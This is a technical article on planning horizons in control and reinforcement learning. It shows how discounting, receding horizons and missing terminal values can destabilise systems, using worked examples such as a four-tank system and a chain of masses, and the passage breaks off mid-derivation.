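# Planning horizons and the time scales of the systems that agents control

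## What a planning horizon and a system's time scale are

A planning horizon is the stretch of future time over which an agent takes the outcomes of its actions into account. An agent is anything that chooses actions by some measure of success, such as a heating controller, a fishing company, a robot, or a trained neural network. The time scale of the system it acts on is how long the system takes to complete most of its response to an action or, if small deviations in the system grow, how long a deviation takes to double. A house warms up over hours, while an upright broom falls over in a second or two.

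A designer can often set an agent's planning horizon with a single number, while physics, biology or people's habits fix the system's time scale. If the horizon is much shorter than the time scale, the agent chooses each action based on the small part of its effect that appears early. Choices that are optimal by the agent's own measure can then make a steady system oscillate, deplete a fishery that regrows slowly, or cause a change that no later action can reverse. Control engineers, economists and AI researchers all work on versions of this problem, using different terms.

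### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in a state, which describes everything about the present that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the negative of a reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

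For a heating controller, the action is the heater's power, and the cost combines the energy bill with the occupants' discomfort. The state has to include the temperature of the walls as well as the air, because warm walls keep heating a room after the heater stops.

The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, perhaps with later ones weighted less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that the greedy rule of taking the largest reward at each step reduces the total in many cases.

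An agent that observes a system and acts on it forms a closed loop with it. "Open loop" means the system is left alone with a constant input, such as a heater stuck at 40% power. A system is stable if it returns to its target state after a small disturbance. A badly designed agent can make the closed loop unstable even when the system is stable in open loop.

### The forms a horizon takes

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses a dog as an example in its entry on *Planning Horizon*. A dog that hears its owner call will run over for a reward it gets on arrival, but it plausibly does nothing for a reward months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year.

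For artificial agents, the simplest horizon is a fixed deadline. The agent adds up rewards until step T and ignores whatever follows. The sum is finite, so the agent doesn't need to weight later rewards less, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer a deadline when a task has a known end. But the horizon shrinks as the deadline approaches. With three steps left, the agent looks only three steps ahead, so its best action depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state.

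A receding horizon keeps its length and moves forward with the agent. The agent plans N steps, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans N steps again. Model predictive control (MPC), the engineering method of controlling a system by optimising over a model of it, works this way. A heating controller might plan the next 24 hours every quarter of an hour, executing the first fifteen minutes of each plan and discarding the rest. If an action has a harmful effect 25 hours later, that effect is outside the plan when the controller chooses the action, and the action has already been carried out by the time the horizon reaches the effect.

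Discounting has no edge at all. Each step of delay multiplies an outcome's weight by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, which gives the return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at 35% and a reward fifty steps away at about 0.5%. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so a discounting agent gives the whole infinite future as much weight as an undiscounted agent gives to that many steps. This number is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. It is only a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, since with γ = 0.99 about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share of the weight. For γ = 0.99 and a share of 5%, this is 299 steps.

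A myopic agent has the shortest planning horizon. It counts only the outcome of the current step, so γ is 0. The term is common in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Dakara and abramdemski, in an entry on the forum LessWrong, describe a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query or task. Whether this is a single step depends on how a step is defined. An AI system that spends a day on one programming task and ignores everything after it is myopic if a step is a task, but looks thousands of steps ahead if a step is a command.

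All four forms are lists of weights on future steps, and one agent may use several. *Agent Design Space*, from the third edition of the same textbook, uses a delivery robot as an example. The module that keeps the robot upright has to plan as if it will run forever. The errand of bringing someone coffee ends whenever the coffee arrives, and a plan for the day covers a fixed number of hours.

### How fast a system responds

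Many systems settle by closing a constant fraction of the remaining gap in each unit of time. When someone turns up the heating, for example, the room approaches its new temperature quickly at first, then more and more slowly. The time constant is the time such a system needs to cover 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of the way, and after three time constants it has covered 95%. An agent whose window is a tenth of the time constant therefore sees about 10% of its action's eventual effect.

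Unstable systems have a doubling time instead. When a weight balanced on top of a light rod one metre long starts to fall, its tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds while the tilt is small. A tilt of a hundredth of a degree, too small to see, grows to ten degrees in ten doublings, or a little over two seconds.

A delay is the time between an action and the start of its effect, such as the ten seconds hot water takes to travel through the pipe to a shower. A delay is a bigger problem than a long time constant for an agent with a short planning horizon. The agent can still foresee the beginning of a slow response, but it foresees no response at all if its horizon is shorter than the delay.

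The natural measure of a stock's time scale is its turnover time, which is the size of the stock divided by the flow through it. A reservoir that holds 10 million cubic metres and passes 2 million a year has a turnover time of five years, and the effects of a management mistake take about that long to fade. In a living stock, the rate of regrowth sets the time scale.

Most real systems have several time scales. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained controllers for a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which detonation waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. In the model's units of time, a combustion front passes a given point in about 0.01, and a wave circles the chamber in about 3.7. Fuel recovers behind a wave in 1 to 10 units, while exhaust and other losses act over 10 to 100. The relevant time scale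 depends on the task. The controllers had to change the number of waves in the engine, and such transitions usually happen on the slowest of these scales.

### From steps to seconds

A discount factor sets an agent's effective horizon in steps, so comparing that horizon with a system's time scale requires knowing how long a step is. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is 100 seconds for an agent that acts once a second and 100 days for an agent that acts once a day.

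This is easy to get wrong, because engineers change the step length for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish the number of steps from physical time, and point out that an agent with a fixed γ becomes more short-sighted as its steps get shorter. Suppose an engineer takes a robot with γ = 0.99 from 10 actions a second to 50 so that it reacts faster. Its effective horizon drops from 10 seconds to 2. To keep the old horizon, the engineer has to replace γ with its fifth root, about 0.998.

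Holme and colleagues chose a horizon in physical time, T, and computed the discount factor from the time between actions, Δt, as γ = 1 − Δt/T. For controllers that could set the fuel pressure separately in sixteen segments of the chamber, T was 10 units and Δt ranged from 0.25 to 8, so γ ranged from 0.975 down to 0.2. All these values of γ correspond to the same horizon of ten units, and training went better than with one fixed γ. The engine responds more slowly to a controller that can only change the pressure everywhere at once, so they gave that controller a horizon of 100 units, or about five milliseconds at laboratory scale.

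One reason not to give every agent a very long horizon is that it makes learning harder. Holme and colleagues note that when the horizon covers more steps, more actions could deserve the credit or blame for each outcome. Very short steps cause another problem, which correcting γ does not solve. Tallec and colleagues prove that the difference any one action makes to the return shrinks in proportion to the step, until estimation errors are much larger than that difference.

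### Training episodes and METR's "time horizon"

The planning horizon is easy to confuse with the length of an episode, which is one run of experience in training, from a starting state to an end. If an agent trains on episodes of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.9, its effective horizon is 10 steps, and the length of the episode hardly matters. The episode does limit how far ahead the objective extends if the learning algorithm assumes that no reward follows the end of the episode. But if the designers cut episodes short only for convenience, the algorithm can add an estimate of the reward that would have followed, and then the objective extends past the cut.

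The second is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

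The result measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long the system works. METR (2026), a clarification by one of the measure's main authors, describes it as the amount of serial human labour that the system can replace, and adds that AI systems are usually much faster than people on tasks they solve. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

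METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The length of the tasks a model can complete does not determine its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it counts outcomes. A model that finishes a week's work may have an objective that gives no weight to anything after delivery. A program that schedules a reservoir over ten years has a ten-year planning horizon but cannot complete a five-minute programming task.

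### The Bellman equation and terminal value

The number of steps that a planner searches does not settle how far ahead it looks, either. The reason is a simple property of the discounted return: the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

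where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that comes next and E stands for the average over chance. This is the Bellman equation. It holds because, in an MDP, the best way to continue depends only on the state the system has reached and not on the route there. The agent can therefore judge an action by its immediate reward plus the value of where it leads.

A planner that looks only one step ahead, but adds the exact value γV(s′) of the state it lands in, picks the same actions as a planner that searches the infinite future. The added quantity is a terminal value, which is an estimate of the value of everything that follows the end of a finite plan. Leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero for every state. A planner without a terminal value therefore rates a plan that ends with an empty reservoir as highly as one that ends with a full reservoir, provided that nothing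 goes wrong before the last step. A planner's behaviour depends on both its horizon and its terminal value.

Computing V exactly is as hard as solving the whole problem, so planners and learning algorithms work with estimates. Discounting helps reduce the error in these estimates. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any guess at V produces a new guess whose largest error is at most γ times that of the old one. Such a map is called a contraction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the strong convergence guarantees of methods that repeat this step to this property. Searching ahead before applying the estimate has a similar effect, because N steps of search shrink the effect of a wrong terminal value by a factor of γ to the power N. With γ = 0.9, ten steps leave at most 35% of the error. With γ = 0.99, they can leave up to 90%, so a short search does little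 to correct a bad terminal value for an agent that gives more weight to the distant future.

### A cost that arrives late

Suppose an action pays 1 now and costs 10 after d steps, and the agent can take it or leave it at every step. A discounting agent values the action at 1 − 10γᵈ. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 21 steps this is −0.09, and the agent declines. At 22 steps it is +0.015, and the agent accepts. The same offer gets different answers from agents with other horizons:

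| Agent | Takes the action if the cost comes after |
|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 1 step or more |
| Receding window of 10 steps, no terminal value | 10 steps or more |
| γ = 0.9, no deadline | 22 steps or more |
| γ = 0.99, no deadline | 230 steps or more |
| One-step planner with the exact terminal value for γ = 0.99 | 230 steps or more |

The one-step planner in the last row is far more cautious than the planner that searches ten steps, because its terminal value includes the penalties still to come. The terminal value can include these penalties only if the state records them. An agent with a fixed deadline declines the action until too little time remains for the penalty to arrive, then takes it at every step until the end.

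If the harm rises from 10 to 10 million, the agent with a ten-step window accepts exactly as before, because it gives no weight to anything outside that window. The agent with γ = 0.9 does better, since it now refuses until the delay reaches 153 steps. But that delay is only seven times as long as before, although the harm is a million times as large.

Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 now faces the offer at every step, with a delay of 22 steps. It gains 1 on each of the first 22 steps, for a total of 22. From then on, each step brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, so the total falls by 9 a step and is below zero after three steps. The agent keeps accepting anyway. Stopping would cancel none of the 22 losses already on their way, and by the agent's own measure the next action is still worth +0.015, just as the first one was.

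By the agent's own measure, this choice is correct, because taking the action at every step forever has a discounted value of about +0.15, against zero for never taking it. The mismatch is a fault only relative to someone who cares about the later outcomes, such as the owner who still has the plant at step 30 or the neighbours who live with what it discharges. If each step carried a 10% chance that the whole business would end and its unpaid bills vanish, then γ = 0.9 would weigh the later outcomes correctly. Whether the mismatch is a fault therefore depends largely on why the discount factor was chosen. Often the reason is to make training easier, rather than an ethical view or a forecast. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting as a common technique for making returns less noisy and helping training converge, and acknowledges that it biases the objective.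 A horizon chosen for that reason may be shorter than anybody affected by the agent would have wanted.

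## How a short look-ahead can destabilise a stable system

In most physical systems, each action changes the state from which the agent makes its next plan, unlike in the late penalty example, where past choices had no influence on the next offer. A harmful effect that falls just beyond the end of one plan becomes part of the starting state of a later plan. If the agent keeps making the same kind of choice, the error can grow from step to step, even in a system that would have settled by itself.

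### Model predictive control without a terminal value

In model predictive control, the designer sets the horizon N directly, so its effect is easy to isolate. Each time it replans, the controller searches for the N actions with the lowest predicted cost, ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)), within limits such as a pump's maximum flow. Here x is the state and u the action. The controller carries out only the first action, u(0), before it replans.

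The function ℓ is the stage cost. It is usually the squared distance from the target plus a weight times the squared action, where the weight sets how heavily ℓ penalises effort. None of the N steps is discounted.

If the horizon N were infinite, the controller would stabilise the system under standard conditions, but that problem is usually too hard to compute. The textbook solution is to keep N finite and add a terminal value, often with a requirement that each plan end close to the target. Many working controllers have neither, and without them a short horizon can destabilise the system. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) explains that model predictive control developed in the process industry without these additions, which are difficult to design for large systems or changing targets.

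### A system with one state

One example is a system whose state is a single number x, with x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), a target of 0 and a stage cost of x² + 3u². Without control (u = 0), x doubles at every step.

With a horizon of one step, the controller minimises x(0)² + 3u(0)². It can't change x(0), so it sets u(0) to zero, and the state doubles.

With a two-step look-ahead, the controller also counts the next state, 2x + u. The second action affects only a state outside the window, so the controller plans to set that action to zero. It chooses the first action to minimise 3u² + (2x + u)², which gives u = −x/2. The next state is then 1.5x, so x still grows.

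With a three-step horizon, the best two-step plan from the next state costs four times that state squared, so the controller minimises 3u² + 4(2x + u)² and chooses u = −8x/7. The next state is 6x/7, so the state now shrinks. In general, if the best plan of N−1 steps costs P·x², a controller with horizon N multiplies the state by 6/(3 + P) at each step, and the best plan of N steps costs (1 + 12P/(3 + P))·x².

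| Horizon | Action | Factor per step | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | unbounded |
| 2 | −0.5x | 1.5 | unbounded |
| 3 | −1.14x | 6/7, or 0.86 | 18.5 |
| 4 | −1.45x | 0.55 | 10.5 |
| Infinite | −1.55x | 0.45 | 10.3 |

Three steps are enough for stability, but the controller then pays 80% more than necessary. A fourth step removes nearly all of the excess.

The three-step controller is stable even though its plans aren't. Starting from 1, it plans to go to 0.86, then 1.29, then 2.57, because effort near the end of the window brings little benefit within it. But it carries out only the first step before making a new plan from 0.86, which again begins with a reduction. Judging by the plans alone, one would wrongly conclude that the closed loop is unstable.

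The required horizon also depends on the penalty on effort. If the weight on u² were below 1 instead of 3, a horizon of two steps would be enough, because acting early would incur only a small penalty. Reducing the penalty shortens the horizon that the controller needs in this system, but lengthens it in the next one.

### Four tanks of water

The one-state system is unstable without a controller, so a short horizon only fails to correct an existing instability. The four-tank laboratory system, by contrast, settles without a controller. Raff and colleagues published an experimental stability study on it in 2006, and Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, call it a standard example of how MPC without a terminal value can fail.

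Two upper tanks drain into two lower tanks, and the controller has to use two pumps to keep the levels in the lower tanks on target. Pump 1 splits its flow between lower tank 1 and upper tank 4, which drains into lower tank 2. Pump 2 splits its flow between lower tank 2 and upper tank 3, which drains into lower tank 1.

If upper tank 3 is slightly too full, it sends too much water into lower tank 1, and a controller set to hold tank 1's level exactly turns pump 1 down. But pump 1 also supplies upper tank 4, whose level now falls. Lower tank 2 then receives too little water from above, so the controller turns pump 2 up to compensate. Pump 2 feeds upper tank 3, which is already too full. The lower levels stay correct while tank 3 fills and tank 4 empties, until a pump reaches its limit or a tank runs dry.

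In control engineering, a system's zero dynamics are the motion of its hidden part while the controlled output stays exactly on target. If that motion diverges, the system is non-minimum-phase.

*Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (Berberich, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) gives a linear approximation of the four tanks, from which one can calculate how fast deviations fade or grow. With constant pump flows, a deviation in any one tank fades by 6% to 8% a step, a time constant of 12 to 15 steps. If the pumps instead hold both lower levels exactly on target, the imbalance between the upper tanks grows by about 6% a step and doubles in about 12 steps.

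The short-horizon controller chooses the second course because its predicted penalty is close to zero. Over a few steps, the lower levels stay almost perfect, the upper levels have little or no weight in the objective, and the pumps do not yet have to do anything extreme. At the next step the imbalance is a little larger, but the controller makes the same choice for the same reasons. A longer plan would include the large pump movements that the growing imbalance eventually requires, so the controller would allow a small error in the lower tanks now to bring the upper tanks back.

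In *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC*, Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne (2021) simulated the nonlinear tank system with a step of 3 seconds. The stage cost was the squared error in the two lower levels plus 0.01 times the squared deviation of the pump flows, with no weight on the upper levels. A horizon of 14 steps (42 seconds) failed to stabilise the system.

Berberich and colleagues used a longer horizon of 30 steps on their linear version, but with a weight of 3 on the lower levels and only 0.0001 on pump effort, the levels diverged. When they required each plan to end at the target, the same controller followed the target with only slight errors. The controller predicted from 400 noisy measurements instead of equations, so noise may have affected how the failure developed, but the controller with the end condition worked under the same kind of noise. A large enough weight on pump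 effort also stabilised the controller without the end condition.

### Cheap effort and the horizon

After the one-state example, it is surprising that a larger penalty on effort helps. Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022) explain the difference in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*. They study stage costs of the form (output)² + ε·(action)², where ε is the weight on effort, and prove opposite results for two classes of system, under technical conditions on how output and hidden state interact.

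If the zero dynamics are stable, any horizon, however short, works if ε, the weight on effort, is small enough. The controller then drives the output to its target very quickly, and the hidden state settles by itself. If the zero dynamics are unstable, the controller fails if ε is below some threshold, which depends on the horizon. As ε approaches 0, the required horizon grows without limit.

One of their examples is small enough to work through. The output is ξ, the hidden state is η, and

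dξ/dt = −2ξ + η + u  
dη/dt = −10ξ + η

Without control (u = 0), the system oscillates, and the oscillations halve in size every 1.4 units of time. If a controller holds ξ at 0, the second equation becomes dη/dt = η, and η doubles every 0.7 units.

A controller with an infinite horizon and a very small penalty on effort keeps ξ at about a fifth of η rather than at 0. This changes the second equation to dη/dt = −η, so the hidden state decays. The deliberate output error adds a total penalty of about 0.02η², which no stabilising controller can avoid. Over a short window, holding ξ at 0 incurs only the penalty on the effort of cancelling η, which is ε times the sum of η² over the window. When ε is small, this is far less than 0.02η², so the short-horizon controller holds ξ at 0 every time.

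The two options carry about the same total penalty when the window is just long enough for the growing effort to matter, which for small ε means a horizon of about ½·ln(0.04/ε). This horizon is 3.0 units of time for ε = 0.0001 and 5.3 for ε = 0.000001, so reducing the penalty on effort a hundredfold adds 2.3 units. The required horizon grows without limit as ε shrinks, but in this example it grows slowly.

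A very high penalty on effort keeps a stable system stable at any horizon, because the controller hardly intervenes. This doesn't work if the system is unstable when left alone. Westenbroek and colleagues describe a class of systems that have this instability and also a hidden state, which the controller neglects if the penalty is low. If the penalty is high, the controller does too little. Below a certain horizon, no penalty stabilises these systems.

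These limits also apply to value iteration when it is stopped early, although the method does not appear to have a horizon. Value iteration improves a guess at the value function by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. If the first guess is zero everywhere, k rounds produce exactly the same controller as planning k steps ahead without a terminal value.

The proofs do not cover reinforcement learning with neural networks, so Westenbroek and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm with a flexible joint and no friction. They trained a controller on 300,000 samples with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When the cost function penalised the angle of the arm, which leaves no hidden state, the algorithm quickly learned to stabilise the arm if the penalty on effort was small. When the cost function penalised the angle of the motor, which makes the zero dynamics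 unstable, the algorithm struggled at every effort penalty they tried. Only the penalised angle differed between the two cases. The results match the theory, although they come from one simulated machine and one algorithm.

### More foresight can make things worse

Stability does not always improve as the horizon grows, so a system may have no single critical horizon above which it is always stable. An engineer therefore cannot rely on lengthening the horizon until the system settles and then adding a margin.

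Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne show this with a chain of six masses joined by springs and dampers, with one end attached to a wall. The controller pushes on the mass at the other end to bring the mass nearest the wall to rest at its target position. The chain is stable by itself. When the controller gives small weights to effort and to the other masses, the closed loop is unstable for a horizon of 2 steps, stable for 3, and unstable again for 4 and 5.

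That list should start with a horizon of 1, which is stable. The controller then counts only the current state, so it applies no force and the chain comes to rest. The same argument holds for any stable system with this kind of cost function. A slightly longer horizon gives the controller a reason to act, but does not let it take the full effect of its actions into account.

The failure at a horizon of 5 is also hard to notice. In the simulation, the chain at first moves almost exactly as it would under an optimal controller. Small oscillations then build up, and eventually the force switches back and forth between its two limits indefinitely. A test that ends before the oscillations build up would miss the failure, and Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne warn that an engineer who relied on short simulations or experiments could easily approve this controller.

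### Why a long enough horizon works

Since trial and error is unreliable, control theorists have looked for a horizon that guarantees stability before anyone runs the system. Write V_N(x) for the cost of the best N-step plan from state x. The usual proof shows that this number falls at every step of the closed loop:

V_N(x(t+1)) ≤ V_N(x(t)) − α·ℓ(x(t), u(t)), with α greater than 0 and at most 1

This is the relaxed dynamic programming inequality. With an infinite horizon it holds with α = 1, because each step reduces the remaining cost by exactly the cost of that step. The relaxed version requires V_N to fall by only a fraction α of the step's cost. If V_N keeps falling and is zero only at the target, the state must approach the target. Summing the inequality over all steps also shows that the total cost is at most 1/α times the lowest possible cost.

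The proof needs one assumption about the system, called cost controllability. There must be a constant C such that, for every state and every horizon,

V_N(x) ≤ C·ℓ_min(x)

where ℓ_min(x) is the stage cost of state x with the cheapest action. In words, the controller can always bring the system to its target for at most C times what the present step costs. If some control law makes the stage cost shrink by a factor ρ per step, after an initial rise by at most a factor c, then C = c/(1−ρ) is large enough. This is where the system's time scale enters, because 1/(1−ρ) is roughly the number of steps that the cost takes to die away. A system that settles ten times more slowly has a constant about ten times as large.

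The argument then has three steps.

1. The whole plan costs at most C times the present stage cost ℓ(0). The N−1 later steps share that amount, so at least one of them, step k, costs no more than C·ℓ(0)/(N−1).
2. After the first action, the controller could follow the old plan as far as step k and make a fresh plan from there to the end of the new window. By cost controllability, the fresh part costs at most C times the stage cost at step k, which is at most C²·ℓ(0)/(N−1).
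3. The best new plan is at least as good as this one. Its cost is therefore at most the old plan's cost, minus the ℓ(0) already paid, plus C²·ℓ(0)/(N−1).

So the inequality holds with α = 1 − C²/(N−1), which is positive if N > 1 + C². A longer horizon helps because it guarantees a point with a lower cost at which to extend the plan by one step.

Later proofs derive a shorter sufficient horizon from the same assumption. The remainder of an optimal plan, from any step onward, is itself optimal, so the remaining cost falls to at most (C−1)/C of its previous value at each step. This reduces the sufficient horizon to about 2C·ln C. Grüne and colleagues then calculated the worst case exactly with a linear programme, which reduced it to about C·ln C. Köhler and colleagues note that this is the least conservative bound obtainable from cost controllability alone, if V_N is the quantity that has to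 fall.

All these horizons are sufficient for stability, but none is necessary. In the one-state example, C is 10.3 and the three bounds require 107, 46 and 24 steps, although 3 steps are enough. The bounds are longer than needed because each must hold for every system with the same C, including the worst, and because a system can be stable even if V_N sometimes rises. The assumption can also fail. Köhler and colleagues mention systems that may not be stable under any finite horizon with a quadratic cost.

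Köhler and Allgöwer compared the horizons that three methods guarantee for the four tanks. They used 3-second steps and weighted the squared errors of the lower levels by 1, those of the upper levels by 0.01 and the pumps by 0.0001.

| Controller | Sufficient horizon | In time |
|---|---|---|
| No terminal value, simple bound | over 600 steps | over 30 minutes |
| Extra weight of 500, 20 steps of each plan carried out before replanning, refined bound | 132 steps | 6.6 minutes |
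| 5 optimised steps, then 25 under a fixed control law | 30 steps | 1.5 minutes |

The half-hour horizon in the first row is the shortest at which this proof rules out instability, but a shorter one might also keep the tanks stable. The 14-step failure doesn't show where the true threshold lies either, because that simulation used different weights.

Cost controllability fails if the cost ignores the levels of the upper tanks. ℓ_min is then zero whenever the lower levels are on target, however far the upper levels have drifted, so no finite C satisfies the condition. Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne handle this case with a weaker assumption, detectability, which requires that a hidden deviation eventually affect the cost. With no weight on the upper levels, but a terminal value of 1,000 times the cost at the end of the plan, they could guarantee stability for a 74-step plan.

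### Terminal values and weighted tails

The most thorough remedy is a terminal value that makes up for the missing future. Let F(x) be the cost that the controller adds for ending a plan in state x. The standard condition is that from every state near the target some action satisfies

F(next state) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u)

The controller can then always extend its old plan by one step without raising the plan's cost. V_N falls by the full stage cost at each step, so α = 1, and any horizon, even a single step, keeps the system stable.

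In the one-state example, let F(x) = w·x². A one-step controller multiplies the state by 6/(3 + w) at each step, so the system is stable when w exceeds 3, although the standard condition requires at least 10.3. At w = 10.3, the terminal value F(x) equals the true cost of the infinite future, and the one-step controller is optimal. A larger w keeps the system stable but wastes effort. As w grows without limit, the controller approaches cancelling the whole deviation in one step, for a total cost of 13 from x = 1, 26% above the optimum.

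Such a function is hard to find for complicated systems. Engineers usually derive one from a linear approximation around the target. The approximation is valid only near the target, so they also require each plan to end in that neighbourhood. With a short horizon, the controller may be unable to reach it in time from many starting states. The usual calculation of the neighbourhood is already intractable for the chain of six masses, which has twelve state variables.

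Even a rough terminal value F shortens the sufficient horizon. Suppose some action always keeps ℓ(x, u) + F(next state) below (1 + e)·F(x), where e measures how far F is from meeting the standard condition. Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne prove that the sufficient horizon is then about C·(ln C − ln(1 + 1/e)). When the terminal value is very poor, e is large and this is close to the old bound of C·ln C. As e approaches 0, the sufficient horizon shrinks to a single step.

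The 30-step design for the four tanks uses a terminal value of this kind, called a finite-tail cost. The controller optimises five steps, simulates 25 more under a simple control law that works near the target, and adds their cost to the plan's total. In the proof, each simulated step reduces the remaining error by 7%, while each optimised step reduces it by little more than 1%, because the proof uses much more information about the fixed law than about the optimiser's choices. The simulated steps also add no actions to search over. But they help only near the target, where the simple law works, so handling a larger range of starting states still requires more optimised steps.

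Changing the stage cost can be easier, and it allows a shorter horizon, but it also changes the controller's goal somewhat. If a system is stable by itself, a large enough weight on control effort guarantees stability at any horizon. For the chain of masses, a weight of 13 on the squared force was enough for a one-step horizon, compared with 0.00001 in the unstable design. The chain then settles more slowly, because the controller applies little force. For the four tanks, the designer can put weight on the upper levels, so that the drift is penalised from the start. With a weight of 0.1 on all levels and a heavy terminal weight, a horizon of 10 steps stabilised the simulated tanks. With a weight of 0.05, Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne used 23 steps, and the lower levels stayed considerably closer to their targets.

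In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) divide the plan into N ordinary steps and a tail of M further steps. The controller optimises all of them but multiplies the costs in the tail by a weight λ. This method needs neither a control law nor a separately designed terminal value. Near the target, a long enough tail satisfies the relaxed inequality with some α. Multiplying that inequality by any λ of at least 1/α raises the fraction from α to at least 1, so the weighted tail meets the standard condition for a terminal value.

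This works only if the ordinary part of the plan ends near the target, which the method does not enforce. Perez and colleagues prove that it does end there whenever the plan's total cost is low enough. Define the neighbourhood of the target as the states from which the unweighted tail cost is at most β, and let d be the lowest stage cost outside it. If the ordinary part of an optimal plan ends outside the neighbourhood, it has been outside at every step, so the plan's total cost includes at least d for each of the N steps and more than λβ for the tail. An optimal plan with a total cost of at most N·d + λβ must therefore end its ordinary part inside the neighbourhood. From every state with such a plan, the controller stabilises the system and keeps finding plans that respect the system's limits.

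Raising the weight λ enlarges this set of states without lengthening the horizon. With a large enough weight, the set includes every state from which the controller can reach the interior of the neighbourhood in N steps. Perez and colleagues give the example of an unstable system with two state variables, controlled with 10 ordinary steps and a tail of 6. The smallest permissible weight was 1.31, and they raised it as far as 10,000 to cover more starting states. The general performance guarantee weakens in proportion, because it only limits the total cost to λ times the optimum. At a weight of 1.31, the cost is at most 31% above the optimum, but at 10,000 the guarantee is too loose to be of much use, though the controller may still perform well in practice.

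## Discounting as a gradual horizon

Unlike a finite window, a discounted sum over an infinite horizon includes every future cost, but minimising it does not guarantee stability. If the discount weights shrink faster than the costs grow, the sum stays finite even as the state grows without bound, and the optimal controller may leave an unstable system unstable or even destabilise a stable one.

### What a finite discounted cost allows

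Suppose the state grows by a factor g at every step. A quadratic stage cost is then multiplied by g² each step, and its discounted value by γg². The sum of discounted costs is finite when γg² is below 1, or equivalently when g is below 1/√γ. With γ = 0.9, the state can grow by up to 5.4% a step, which doubles it every 13 steps. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5% a step, or a doubling every 138 steps.

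*Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* (Granzotto, 2019) makes the same point for general costs. A finite total only forces the discounted stage costs towards zero, while the stage costs themselves may diverge. Granzotto quotes an earlier complaint by Rudolf Kalman, who solved the undiscounted problem for linear systems, that engineers wrongly assumed an optimal controller was stable.

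For a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), a change of variables shows what the discounted controller does stabilise. Let x̂(k) = γ^(k/2)·x(k) and û(k) = γ^(k/2)·u(k). The discounted cost of x and u equals the undiscounted cost of x̂ and û, and the new variables obey

x̂(k+1) = √γ·(A x̂(k) + B û(k))

Controlling a system with a discount is therefore the same as controlling a scaled system without one, where every next state is multiplied by √γ. Under standard conditions, the optimal value function falls at every step of the scaled system, which proves that the optimal controller stabilises it. After k steps, the real state is γ^(−k/2) times the scaled one, so it can grow while the scaled one shrinks. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues could find no reference for this derivation, though specialists seemed to know it, so they wrote it out in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time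 systems with discounted optimal control* (2017).

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves the counterpart in continuous time. If the weight on time t is e^(−t/τ), discounting has the same effect on the value function as subtracting 1/(2τ) from every growth rate of the system. The tilt of the one-metre rod grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second. If τ is below 0.16 seconds, the subtraction makes that rate negative, so the optimal controller is the one for a rod that stands up by itself.

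### The one-state system with a discount

The system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with stage cost x² + 3u² needed a window of three steps when nothing was discounted. With an infinite discounted horizon, the lowest possible cost from x is P·x² for some number P, and the Bellman equation becomes

P·x² = x² + min over u of [ 3u² + γP·(2x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 3u + γP(2x + u) = 0. With q = γP, the solution is

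u = −2q·x/(3 + q), next state = 6x/(3 + q)

The state shrinks only if q is greater than 3. To find the γ that this requires, put u back into the Bellman equation, which gives P = 1 + 12q/(3 + q). Multiplying both sides by γ and solving for γ yields

γ = q(3 + q)/(3 + 13q)

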